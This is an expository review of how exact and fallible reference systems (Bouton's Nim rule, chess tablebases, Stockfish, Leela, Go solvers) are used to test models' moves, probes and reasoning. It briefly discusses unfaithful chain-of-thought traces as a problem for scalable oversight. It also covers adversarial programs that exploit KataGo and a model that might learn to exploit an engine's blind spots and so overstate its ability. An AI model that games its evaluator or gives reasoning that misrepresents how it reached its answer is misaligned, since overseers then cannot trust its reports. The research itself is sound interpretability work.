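# Checking an AI model's reasoning against a stronger reference system

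## What a reference system can tell us about a model

A reference system is an outside program or body of results whose answers researchers treat as correct when they check an AI model. Examples include chess engines, databases of solved endgames, search algorithms and proof checkers. The simplest use is to mark a model's answers right or wrong. Researchers also use reference systems for the harder task of testing claims about how a model reaches its answers.

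The models in question are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer turns a list of numbers from the layer before into a new list. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and the fixed numbers that govern the arithmetic are its weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically, in many small steps, until the outputs fit the data or earn a high score. Nobody writes down the resulting method, so researchers have to work it out from the weights and activations. This is called mechanistic interpretability.

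A reference system's account of a model can be convincing and wrong. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that faithful explanations, which describe what actually produced an output, are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random so that it had learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, two common methods still found apparent traces of whether each review was positive or negative. A standard statistical correction removes this result. In other cases that are harder to correct, the effects are well above chance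 but no larger than those from a random network.

Usually no answer key exists to expose such a mistake. For example, no outside source lists the intermediate values a language model should compute when it judges a film review. Games and mathematics are the main exceptions, and much of the evidence comes from game-playing networks. These typically combine a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, with a value network, which estimates the result, for instance on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Strong programs add search, trying out possible continuations and scoring the positions they lead to before choosing a move. The Elo system turns results between players into ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should average about 0.91 points a game, with a draw counting as half a point.

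Many language models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the answer, which can also be checked. Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which traces were not entirely faithful to how the model reached its answer. How far anyone can rely on them matters for scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

### Three questions

A claim that a model "reasons correctly" can mean at least three things:

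1. The model's answer is right.
2. A particular intermediate quantity, or a written step, is right.
3. That quantity or step produced the answer.

A reference system can determine whether a model's answer is right, and often whether a step in its reasoning is right. But it can't show by itself that the step produced the answer, because it contains no information about the model. To test that, someone has to change the step and see what happens to the model's answer.

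A reference system can show that a model's answers are correct without showing how the model computes them. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied very small networks, with a single hidden layer, that had learned to combine permutations, or reorderings, of five or six items. Two reorderings applied in turn always give another reordering, so a multiplication table supplies every correct answer, and the networks' test accuracy was perfect. Chughtai and colleagues had earlier studied the same kind of network on the same task and described one algorithm. Stander and colleagues found a different one, in which neurons sort permutations into blocks such as "all those that put item 5 in first place".

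*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then concluded that both accounts had left much of the internal structure unrevealed, and proposed a third that combined them. The multiplication table could not show which of the three accounts was right, since they all describe networks that give the same correct answers. The paper tested its account with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to derive a guaranteed level of accuracy. This worked for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks where it failed did not fit the explanation, which is some evidence that the test works.

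### A worked example: Nim with piles of 3, 4 and 5

Nim is simple enough that we can answer all three questions about it by hand. Two players take turns removing counters from several piles. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, Bouton (1901) named the game and proved how to play it perfectly.

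The rule is to write the pile sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. An odd count gives a 1 below the line and an even count gives a 0. The result is the XOR of the pile sizes.

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **XOR** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The XOR here is 010, which is 2. A player wants to leave the opponent a position whose XOR is zero. Every move from such a position makes the XOR nonzero, because it changes exactly one pile and so turns at least one column from even to odd. From any other position, some move makes the XOR zero. To find it, the player picks a pile with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flips that pile's digit in every odd column. The pile shrinks because its leftmost changed digit goes from 1 to 0. The empty table has an XOR of zero, so the player who keeps leaving an XOR of zero takes the last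 counter.

With 3, 4 and 5 on the table, only the twos column is odd and only the pile of 3 has a 1 there. The player to move therefore wins, but only by taking two counters from that pile. This leaves 1, 4 and 5, which appears in Bouton's list of "safe combinations". The other eleven legal moves all lose against a perfect opponent.

If a network makes the winning move, we still know very little about its method. A random choice would find that move one time in twelve. The rule "take two from the smallest pile" also finds it, but fails on 2, 4 and 5, where the only winning move takes one counter from the pile of 2. Testing more positions rules out shortcuts like this one, but very different methods can still get every position right. For three piles of up to seven counters, a table of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 rows would be enough. Garrido Merchán (2026) points out in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming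 Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* that such a table is already a neural network. Garrido Merchán also had a language model write out a network's weights for Nim, with no training, and that network plays perfectly without any table entries, so an answer key can't distinguish a network that calculates its moves from one that looks them up.

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) describes a less obvious alternative for a network that receives both the previous board and the current one. Suppose the piles were 3, 4 and 7, which have an XOR of zero, and the opponent took two from the 7. The network can compare 7 with 5, identify that they differ only in the twos column, and flip that binary digit in the pile of 3. This gives the winning reply without combining all three piles. In Riis's experiments with twenty piles, a network given both boards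 learned to restore the XOR to zero, while accuracy stayed low for one given a single board.

A language model may also make a correct move by using a strategy memorised from its training text. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised Nim by rewording its rules in three ways. The models mostly played about as well as before, and Nim frequently appeared by name in summaries of their reasoning traces.

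Suppose a researcher uses labels from Bouton's rule to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a chosen quantity from the network's activations. The probe returns 2 for this position and the correct XOR for positions it has not seen before. This is progress, because a network that only followed the rule "take two from the smallest pile" would not need to compute the XOR. The researcher should still run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, in case the probe is computing the XOR itself from pile sizes recorded in the activations.

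Even a sound probe result shows only that a model contains the information, not that the model uses it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) took language models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good play, and tested them on boards that no legal game can reach. Probes separated these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, but the models still produced ordinary moves, just as they did on legal boards.

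Likewise, if a reasoning trace contains the line "3 XOR 4 XOR 5 = 2", the step is valid, but the model may still have chosen its move some other way. Explanations in words are especially easy to accept. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method that turns a model's activations into text. One such text describes the model as deciding to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful. According to the paper, any check should be able to refute the explanation, and researchers should test some of the explanation's predictions by intervening on the model.

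**Altering the XOR.** Such a test is easy to design in Nim. We leave the piles unchanged and overwrite the network's activations so that the probe reads 3 instead of 2. (One common way to do this is activation patching, which copies activations from another input.) Under Bouton's rule, an XOR of 3 would mean flipping both binary digits of the pile of 3, which empties it. If the network's move depends on this value, the network should now take all three counters. That leaves piles of 4 and 5, from which the opponent can win. A reference would mark the move wrong, but it would be the best evidence so far that the network uses the XOR.

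*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The researchers changed its activations until a probe decoded a board with one tile altered, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on that board. A follow-up, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found that such changes mostly worked in the middle layers and early in the game. Changes in the last two layers seemed to have no effect on the predicted next move, although a probe could read the board there with close to its best accuracy.

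Neither outcome is fully conclusive. If the move stays the same, the network may not use the value, or it may have another way of arriving at the same move. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and treats it as a basic problem for causal methods, because several incompatible explanations can then each pass the test.

If the move changes as predicted, the value affects the move, but we still don't know how the network computed it. A probe could also find a 2 in a network that uses Riis's two-board method, because 7 XOR 5 is also 2, and altering that 2 could change the move. Showing the network a false previous board of 3, 4 and 6 could distinguish the two methods. Since 6 XOR 5 is 3, a network using Riis's method should wrongly take the whole pile of 3, while a network that combines the current piles should still take two.

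### Exact and fallible references

An exact reference is right by construction. Examples include Bouton's rule, a proof checker, a program that enforces the rules of a game, and an endgame tablebase, which lists the result under perfect play for every position with few enough pieces. A fallible reference, such as a chess engine or an expert's answer key, is strong but sometimes wrong.

The difference shaped an early study of this type, whose subjects were people. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) wanted millions of chess moves reliably labeled as mistakes or not. Biswas and Regan had already compared human moves with an engine's choices on a large scale. Anderson and colleagues decided against using engines to label moves, because an engine's top choice isn't guaranteed to be the best move. An engine may also score one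 move above another when both lead to the same result, and there is no clear rule for deciding from its scores which moves are errors.

Anderson and colleagues used a tablebase for chess positions with at most six pieces. A tablebase is built backwards from finished games, filling in each position from the ones it can lead to. This gives every position a minimax value, which is the result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly. A blunder is a move that worsens this value for the player who makes it, as when a forced win becomes a draw. The researchers extracted 24.6 million decisions from about 200 million amateur games on an internet chess server, and 880,000 from 1 million tournament games. They left out lost positions because no move can make the result worse.

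The tablebase also provided a measure of a position's danger, the share of legal moves that are blunders. In a sample of amateur decisions, half of them blunders, this measure predicted whether the player had blundered with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. These patterns would not be visible in a win-loss record. The tablebase could not show what the players were thinking, so the study covers only whether their answers were right or wrong.

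An exact reference is exact only for the question it was built to answer. If two chess moves both keep a draw, the tablebase rates them equal, even when one sets the opponent a much harder problem. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the move that is easier for the opponent could count as a kind of blunder, but their definition doesn't include it.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained a system modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, to play Nim against itself, and used the XOR rule to check its policy and value networks. With five piles, the value network correctly classified positions as won or lost about 90% of the time after 500 rounds of training. With seven piles, its accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, and the move the policy network ranked highest was hardly better than a random one. The seven-pile system's Elo rating still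 rose for roughly the first 420 rounds, because the rating only compared the system with its own earlier versions.

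## How far tablebases, engines and solvers can be trusted

A tablebase works backwards from finished games, while an engine searches forwards from the position on the board and usually stops long before the game would end. This difference explains most of what follows about their reliability.

### Tablebases

To build a tablebase for king and rook against king, a program lists every legal arrangement of the three pieces, with either side to move. It marks each checkmate as lost for the side to move. If a player can move to a position that is lost for the opponent, the program marks the current position as won. If every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, it marks the current position as lost. It repeats these two steps until it can mark no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws. The number of rounds needed to mark a position gives its distance to mate,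 assuming that the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser delays mate as long as possible.

Chess tablebases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including both kings. According to revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, there are 423,836,835,667,331 distinct legal positions with exactly seven pieces, and the Syzygy tables store them in 18.4 terabytes. In one of these positions, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before the winner makes a decisive capture. (A half-move is one move by one player.)

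Tablebases measure the fastest win differently. Some give the distance to mate, while the Syzygy tables give the distance to the next winning capture, pawn move or mate, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The best move listed for a won position can therefore differ between two tablebases, even though both are exact.

A tablebase is also only as accurate as the program that built it. Garrido Merchán built small tablebases from scratch and checked them against outside results. For king and rook against king, the position counts matched an independent public computation, and the longest forced mate, 16 moves, matched the figure in a 1970 thesis. A solver written separately by another AI model listed 223,944 positions instead of 175,168 because it included illegal positions in which Black is in check on White's turn. Without them, the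 counts agreed.

### Engines

Nobody can build such a table for a full chessboard, so researchers use engines. The two main ones are Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

Stockfish's search is based on minimax. It tries each move, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on, scores the positions at the end of each line with a small neural network, and assumes that both players choose what is best for themselves. It searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, and skips lines that best play could never reach, without affecting the result. It outputs a score and a principal variation, the line of best play for both sides.

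Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) explain in *Chess AI* that Stockfish drops lines that look bad and searches some others less deeply, returning to them only at greater depths. A reported depth of 30 therefore doesn't mean that it has examined every line of 30 half-moves. According to the official Stockfish FAQ, version 15.1 considers an average of about 1.5 moves per half-move at depth 50, while a typical position offers 20 to 40. As a result, it misses some short mates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth.

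Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends its effort more selectively. Each simulation follows moves from the current position to a new one, and the value network scores the new position. At each step, the search takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions reached through that move so far, and U is an exploration bonus:

U = C × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and C is a factor that grows slowly. After the last simulation, the engine plays the move it has tried most often. The search may rarely try a good move if its P is low and its early results are poor.

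### What an engine's score means

Engines report scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +1.00 once meant an advantage worth about one pawn. Since Stockfish 15.1, released in 2022, it has meant that Stockfish has a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Nearly all the other games would be draws, so the expected result is about 0.75 points a game.

The chess site Lichess converts scores differently. Its formula, quoted in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, simplifies to:

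winning chance = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

The formula gives 59% for +1.00. It has no separate figure for draws, so it is fairer to compare the 59% with Stockfish's 0.75 points, but the gap is still large.

Stockfish's evaluation scale also changes between versions. Since a change on 1 September 2026, Stockfish shows about 100 centipawns where it used to show 78, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). Only the displayed values changed, so Stockfish still plays the same moves. But a researcher who counts every loss of 100 centipawns or more as a blunder would now find more blunders in the same games.

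### Exact solvers for Go endgames

Nobody can build an equivalent of the chess tablebases for Go, because Go does not become simpler as a game progresses, the way chess does when pieces leave the board. Late in a Go game, however, stones that can no longer be captured may divide the board into separate areas, where a move in one has no effect on the others. Nim has the same structure, since each pile is a separate small game and the XOR of the pile sizes combines them.

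Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used a solver for Go puzzles that divide into independent areas. The solver finds these areas by identifying the safe stones and territory, then searches each area separately. For each possible move, it calculates an incentive, a measure of how much the move improves the player's position. If one incentive is at least as good as all the others, that move is optimal and the solver stops searching. If the leading incentives can't be ranked against each other, it searches further to decide between those moves. It can solve puzzles that take more than 60 moves to play out, but only if they divide into independent areas.

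### Engines against perfect play

Without any exact reference, we can still tell that even the best engines make mistakes. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that when these engines play themselves, White wins some games and Black wins others. Under perfect play, every game from the same starting position would have the same result.

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) measured Leela's mistakes in nine endings with three or four pieces. As with blunders in the study by Anderson and colleagues, a move counted as a mistake only if it worsened the result under perfect play, so a slow win did not count. Across 20.7 million positions, a strong network playing without search made about 47,600 mistakes, a rate of 0.23%. With 400 simulations per move, it made 714, all in four-piece endings.

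Error rates varied widely around the average. In queen against rook, the network without search went wrong in 0.15% of won positions but 2.01% of drawn ones, which make up only 3.4% of that ending. The network also made more errors at distances from mate that few positions share, perhaps because it had seen fewer such positions in training.

Search occasionally made Leela's choice of move worse. In one position, the policy network gave the winning pawn move a slightly higher probability than a king move that only draws. The value network scored the king move higher, and Leela chose it in searches of up to 1,600 simulations. Leela returned to the pawn move only at about 2,700 simulations.

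Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela 0.29.0 on 17 endings with three to five pieces. They used a 1% sample of the five-piece positions and left out castling and en passant captures. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Some endings were much harder than others:

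| Ending | Result under perfect play | Stockfish mistakes | Leela mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v rook | Draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Bishop and knight v pawn | Draw | 7.5% | 3.55% |
| Rook v pawn | Draw | 4.12% | 3.14% |
| Queen and rook v pawn | Draw | 0.54% | 3.44% |
| Queen v bishop | Win | 0.11% | 0.38% |

Some of Stockfish's mistakes would surprise a human player. In won positions with queen and rook against pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes came when White was attacking the pawn, which people would usually capture.

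These error rates don't apply to the engines in normal use. To match the engines' strengths, Sadmine and colleagues limited both to an Elo rating of 2850, the highest limit Stockfish then offered. Stockfish applies such a limit by lowering its skill level, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019). At full strength, Stockfish 15.1 has a rating above 4000 on some lists. Stockfish's network scores positions but does not propose moves, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained a move from the network alone.

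They then repeated the test on four sets of four-piece positions, letting the engines search up to 400 nodes (positions examined). Both engines made far fewer mistakes. Leela still made fewer than the other engine, but the gap narrowed. Error rates also depend on the setup. Leela's error rate of 4.6% in drawn queen-against-rook positions is more than twice what Haque and colleagues found with an earlier version.

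KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, made more errors when checked against an exact reference. Husna and Müller gave it 22 published endgame puzzles in which White moves first and can win by half a point. Its strong network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and 74% with a search of 100 visits. On 126 easier positions, taken from perfectly played games, the figures were 94% and 98%.

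More search did not reliably help. As the researchers raised the limit to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo still ranked a losing move first after more than 200,000 visits. It estimated White's chance of winning at below 40%, although White can force a win. In matches against the solver, with 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of games from the 126 positions.

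The study also shows how much measured accuracy depends on the definition of a correct move. On another set of 345 positions, KataGo's strong network, without any search, always chose a move that kept the best possible result, but it met the stricter standard of choosing a move with the highest incentive only 73% of the time.

### Blind spots

A reference system with a low average error rate can still be unreliable for an experiment if its mistakes cluster in the positions the researcher wants to study. Zhou and Riis distinguish between two levels of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, while an "expert" finds the best move in any legal position. A champion can steer the game towards positions it handles well. Engine ratings mostly measure this kind of success, but a reference needs to be an expert, at least on the positions in the experiment.

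Neural networks have difficulty learning parity rules, which depend on whether a count is odd or even, such as Bouton's rule for Nim. Seeing most of a chessboard is usually enough for a reasonable guess about who is winning, but hiding a single binary digit makes parity impossible to infer, so a network can't improve by learning part of the pattern. Zhou and Riis tested Leela on a chess position that imitates Nim with piles of 3 and 2, where a player may take only one or two counters at a time. The policy network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. The value network judged the winning move correctly, and Leela switched to it after searching a few nodes. Search usually makes up for this weakness in chess, but it has much less useful information to guide it on large Nim boards, where the value network did no better than guessing.

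Engines can miss forced wins. Zhou and Riis report that Leela searched more than a million nodes without finding White's forced mate in five moves, in a position from a game between Stockfish and Leela. Maharaj and colleagues tried a harder case, Plaskett's puzzle, which several grandmasters failed to solve at a tournament in 1987 before Mikhail Tal solved it. In the corrected version, White can force mate in 15 moves but has to give up a knight while already behind in material.

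Leela had not found the mate after searching 60 million nodes. Its policy network gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4%. It gave a capture 15.8%, and 92.5% of the search then went to that capture. Stockfish 14 found the mate at depth 37, after 24 minutes and nearly 1.9 billion positions. On the original version of the puzzle, which White also wins, Stockfish's score at depth 30 was −2.84, and the winning move was not among its top five. By depth 39 the score had risen to +3.99.

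Leela had trouble mainly with the first move. Once the researchers played it, Leela found the rest after 5.5 million nodes, while Stockfish needed about 500 million. An engine's failure to find a win is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Finding one is much stronger evidence that the position is won, because another program can check the line against every reply.

Husna and Müller cite work by Wang and colleagues, who trained programs specifically to exploit weaknesses in the Go engine KataGo. The programs won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without search, and more than 97% when it used some search. One attack exploited an easily fixed programming oversight that made KataGo pass when far ahead, even if passing lost the game immediately. Another, the "cyclic attack", works because KataGo fails to detect that its stones are being surrounded. A model trained against an engine's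 scores might learn to exploit similar weaknesses by accident, and its scores would then overstate its ability.

### Checking every position

For small chess endings, researchers can test a network on every legal position, so no blind spot goes undiscovered. Garrido Merchán did this with two more networks that, like the Nim network, were written by a language model. One plays king and rook against king and was tested on all 175,168 legal positions with the network to move. The other plays king and queen against king and was tested on all 144,508 such positions.

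| | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 100% | 100% |
| Mate delivered when available in one move | 84.9% | 100% |
| Moves that shorten the distance to mate | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Games won against the most difficult replies | 0.57% | 9.13% |

The last row comes from 3,000 simulated games per network, and the other rows cover every relevant position. If Garrido Merchán had tested only legality and mates in one, the queen network would have looked perfect.

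The network would look almost perfect by the standard Haque and colleagues used for Leela. It never allowed an avoidable stalemate or lost its queen unnecessarily. Apart from the 50-move rule, those are the only ways to throw away the win in this ending, so its moves kept the theoretical win. But it usually made no progress toward mate, which shows up in the tablebase's distance to mate but not in its win, draw and loss labels.

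### Choosing a reference

A sensible rule is to use an exact reference wherever one answers the question, and otherwise an engine whose likely errors are much smaller than the effect under study. Researchers should run the engine with search and at full strength, and report its version, depth and scoring scale. They can first test it on solved positions similar to those in the experiment. If a conclusion depends on only a few positions, running both Stockfish and Leela is worthwhile, since they search differently and miss different things.

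Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, argue that a chess engine is good enough for measuring weak players. They call it a "sufficiently high-resolution ruler" for the mistakes language models make, which are often very large, though they do not treat its scores as the truth because nobody has solved chess.

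One study measured centipawn loss, the amount by which a move lowers the player's score. It set negative losses to zero, capped losses at 1,000 and counted illegal moves as 1,000. With Stockfish 17.1 at depth 30 as the reference, the average loss over 1,500 positions was 808 for GPT-3.5, 540 for GPT-4o and 464 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Leela averaged 25 with two seconds per move. Stockfish's own errors would have to be very large to change that ranking. Many of the losses also came from illegal moves, which a rule checker identifies exactly. GPT-3.5 made illegal moves in 74.7% of positions and GPT-5 in 33.8%.

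The argument weakens as the player improves. In one position from the Ruy López, a standard opening, both Leela and GPT-4o chose a well-known reply that lost 13 centipawns by Stockfish's scores. Leela's average loss across the familiar opening positions was 3.9 centipawns. Differences this small could be Leela's mistakes or Stockfish's, and we can't tell which because no exact reference covers these positions.

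## Finding concepts inside a network with labels from an engine

An engine can label concepts as well as moves. Programmers used to write engines' evaluations by hand, adding up separate scores for concepts such as king safety and mobility. Researchers can use those scores to look for the same concepts in a neural network's activations, and the standard tool for this is a probe.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) is an influential early study of this kind. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it could not have picked up human concepts from human games.

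### How probing works

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. The bishop pair, for example, is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as mobility, take many values. Mobility scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. The researchers used the components of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation as concepts and wrote 116 more themselves.

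The researchers drew 100,000 games at random from a database of human play, used a program to compute the concepts for every position, and removed duplicates. They trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions and kept others for testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so a probe could not score well by always giving the more common answer.

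Next, they ran the AlphaZero network on these positions and recorded its activations. The main part of the network has 20 layers, each of which produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers. A probe multiplies each number in one layer by a weight and adds up the results:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here z stands for the activations, w for the probe's weights and b for a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns the sum into a probability. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) give the full formula for fitting the probe in an earlier, longer version of the paper. The fit chooses the w and b that minimise

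loss = (1/N) × Σ (g(zₙ) − c(xₙ))² + λ × (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

where N is the number of training positions and c(xₙ) is the label of position n. The first part is the average squared error. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, and λ sets its strength. If λ is 0.01, a weight of 2 adds 0.02 to the loss, so it is worth having only if it reduces the average squared error by more than that. The penalty pushes most weights to zero. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidental patterns in the training positions. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed throughout.

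The researchers score the probe on the test positions. For concepts with many values, they use r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

McGrath and colleagues also trained control probes on the network's input, on an untrained network and on random labels. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used another control in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a study of AlphaZero playing Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the shapes that matter in Hex. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the scrambled boards from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference would be zero for a probe that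 only counted pieces.

### What the probes found in AlphaZero

Once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps, r² for Stockfish 8's total score exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 steps, then became much clearer. Within a trained network, prediction scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run gave similar results.

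Several concepts, especially ones about pawns, had low scores in every layer. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty may be partly responsible, because information about pawns is often spread over many squares and a probe with few nonzero weights can't collect it all.

They also tried to predict the value network's output from the concepts alone. Using only the difference in the number of each type of piece, they recovered weights close to the values beginners learn, which are three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. The weights settled near these values after 128,000 steps.

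### Why a weaker player can supply the labels

AlphaZero had already beaten Stockfish in a 2017 match, as *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World* recounts. Labels from a weaker player can still be used to test a stronger one because they only have to be right about the concept, just as a club player can correctly count the bishops in a grandmaster's game.

Concepts that involve judgement need more care. Stockfish 8 calculates its king-safety score with a formula, so the score is always a correct label for what the formula computes. If a probe can predict the score well from AlphaZero's activations, those activations contain the information in the formula, whether or not the formula is a good guide to the king's safety. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) treats Stockfish 8's concepts this way, as functions of the position whose usefulness doesn't depend on how well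 the engine plays. It also explains that researchers still use this old version because Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation in 2023.

The probe's largest errors included 12 positions where its prediction of Stockfish 8's total score was far too favourable to White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a pending capture because the engine's search plays out the exchange before scoring the position. AlphaZero's network can't always rely on its search to do this, so the probe's predictions may have been closer to the true value of these positions than Stockfish's scores were.

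A reference's weakness matters more when a probe fails. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) studied Stockfish 14.1, which contained both a neural network and the older hand-written evaluation. They tried to predict the network's scores for 100,000 positions from a weighted sum of the hand-written concepts. The paper reports that this explained less than 50% of the variation, but its figures for the individual concepts, which should add up to the same total, come to about 75%. With either figure, the old concepts leave a substantial part of the network's evaluation unexplained.

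King safety accounted for 8.6% of the variation in the hand-written evaluation but only 1.9% in the network's. Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions where the two evaluations strongly disagreed and found that the hand-written one often overestimated the danger from an immediate attack by a rook or queen, while the network's was more realistic. A poor match can therefore mean that the network has a better version of the concept than the one in the labels.

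### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts that a researcher thought to define. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that instead learns features from the activations, by rebuilding each set of activations as a sum of only a few of its features. Researchers then have to work out what each feature represents, usually without correct labels to check against.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies small language models that learned to predict the next move from written lists of chess or Othello moves. These models never see a board, but a program can replay the moves to determine exactly which piece is on each square and use that to supply labels. In chess, this gives 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3".

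The researchers used two measures. For coverage, they found the feature that best detects each property and averaged the scores. For reconstruction, they found every feature that is right at least 95% of the time when it signals a property, then used these features together to rebuild the board in new games. Both measures range from 0 to 1 and penalise missed pieces and false alarms.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
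|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for untrained models show that the autoencoders detected something the models had learned. Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because a single feature may detect a knight on f3 only in certain common arrangements of pieces, but several such features together detect it in most cases. The probes show that the activations contain nearly all of the board, so the autoencoders missed information that the models had. Without knowing the actual boards, a researcher could easily have concluded that the models represented the game incompletely.

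Autoencoders with 8,192 features rebuilt boards better than those with 4,096, although the two sizes scored equally on standard measures. But the board measures give a feature no credit for detecting something outside the researchers' list.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied related methods to Leela's network. They looked at the squares where a feature was most active, wrote a chess rule to describe them, and had a program check the rule on other positions. One feature marked the opponent's knights without error. Another seemed to mark checks that force the loss of a rook or queen. The rule held in 71.5% of the cases where that feature was active, but the feature was active in only 11.6% of the cases that fit the rule. The researchers think such gaps arise because several features share one human concept, so the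 written rule covers more cases than any one of them.

### Do deeper layers become "alien"?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, examines a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts. The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 (guessing would give 50%). They describe this decline as a drift toward "alien representations".

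The drop shows the concepts became harder for these probes to read. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same pattern in AlphaZero for threats, material and some other concepts, and offered more ordinary explanations. The network may use the information in an early layer and then discard it, or later layers may store it in a form that a simple probe can't read. A network's last layers have to produce a move, and they may no longer need a record of who controls the centre.

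The choice of probes adds to the doubt. The network divides its input into 79 tokens, or units of text, and two of the three kinds of probe read only the token for the chosen move. The third kind read all 79 but did worse, at 57–67% on standard positions. Two of the concepts concern advancing pawns on one side of the board, so an early-layer probe on the move token may partly detect that the chosen move is a pawn advance. The labelled positions came from a test suite of 1,500, far fewer than were used for AlphaZero. The paper also reports no results for an untrained network or random labels.

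Evidence from other networks also counts against a general drift. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that the bishop pair was clearest in AlphaZero's middle to late layers. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found long-term concepts most readable in the middle layers and short-term ones in the last. Lin and colleagues found a late-layer feature in Leela that is easy for people to understand. It marks the destination square of the network's top move and was correct 99.2% of the time.

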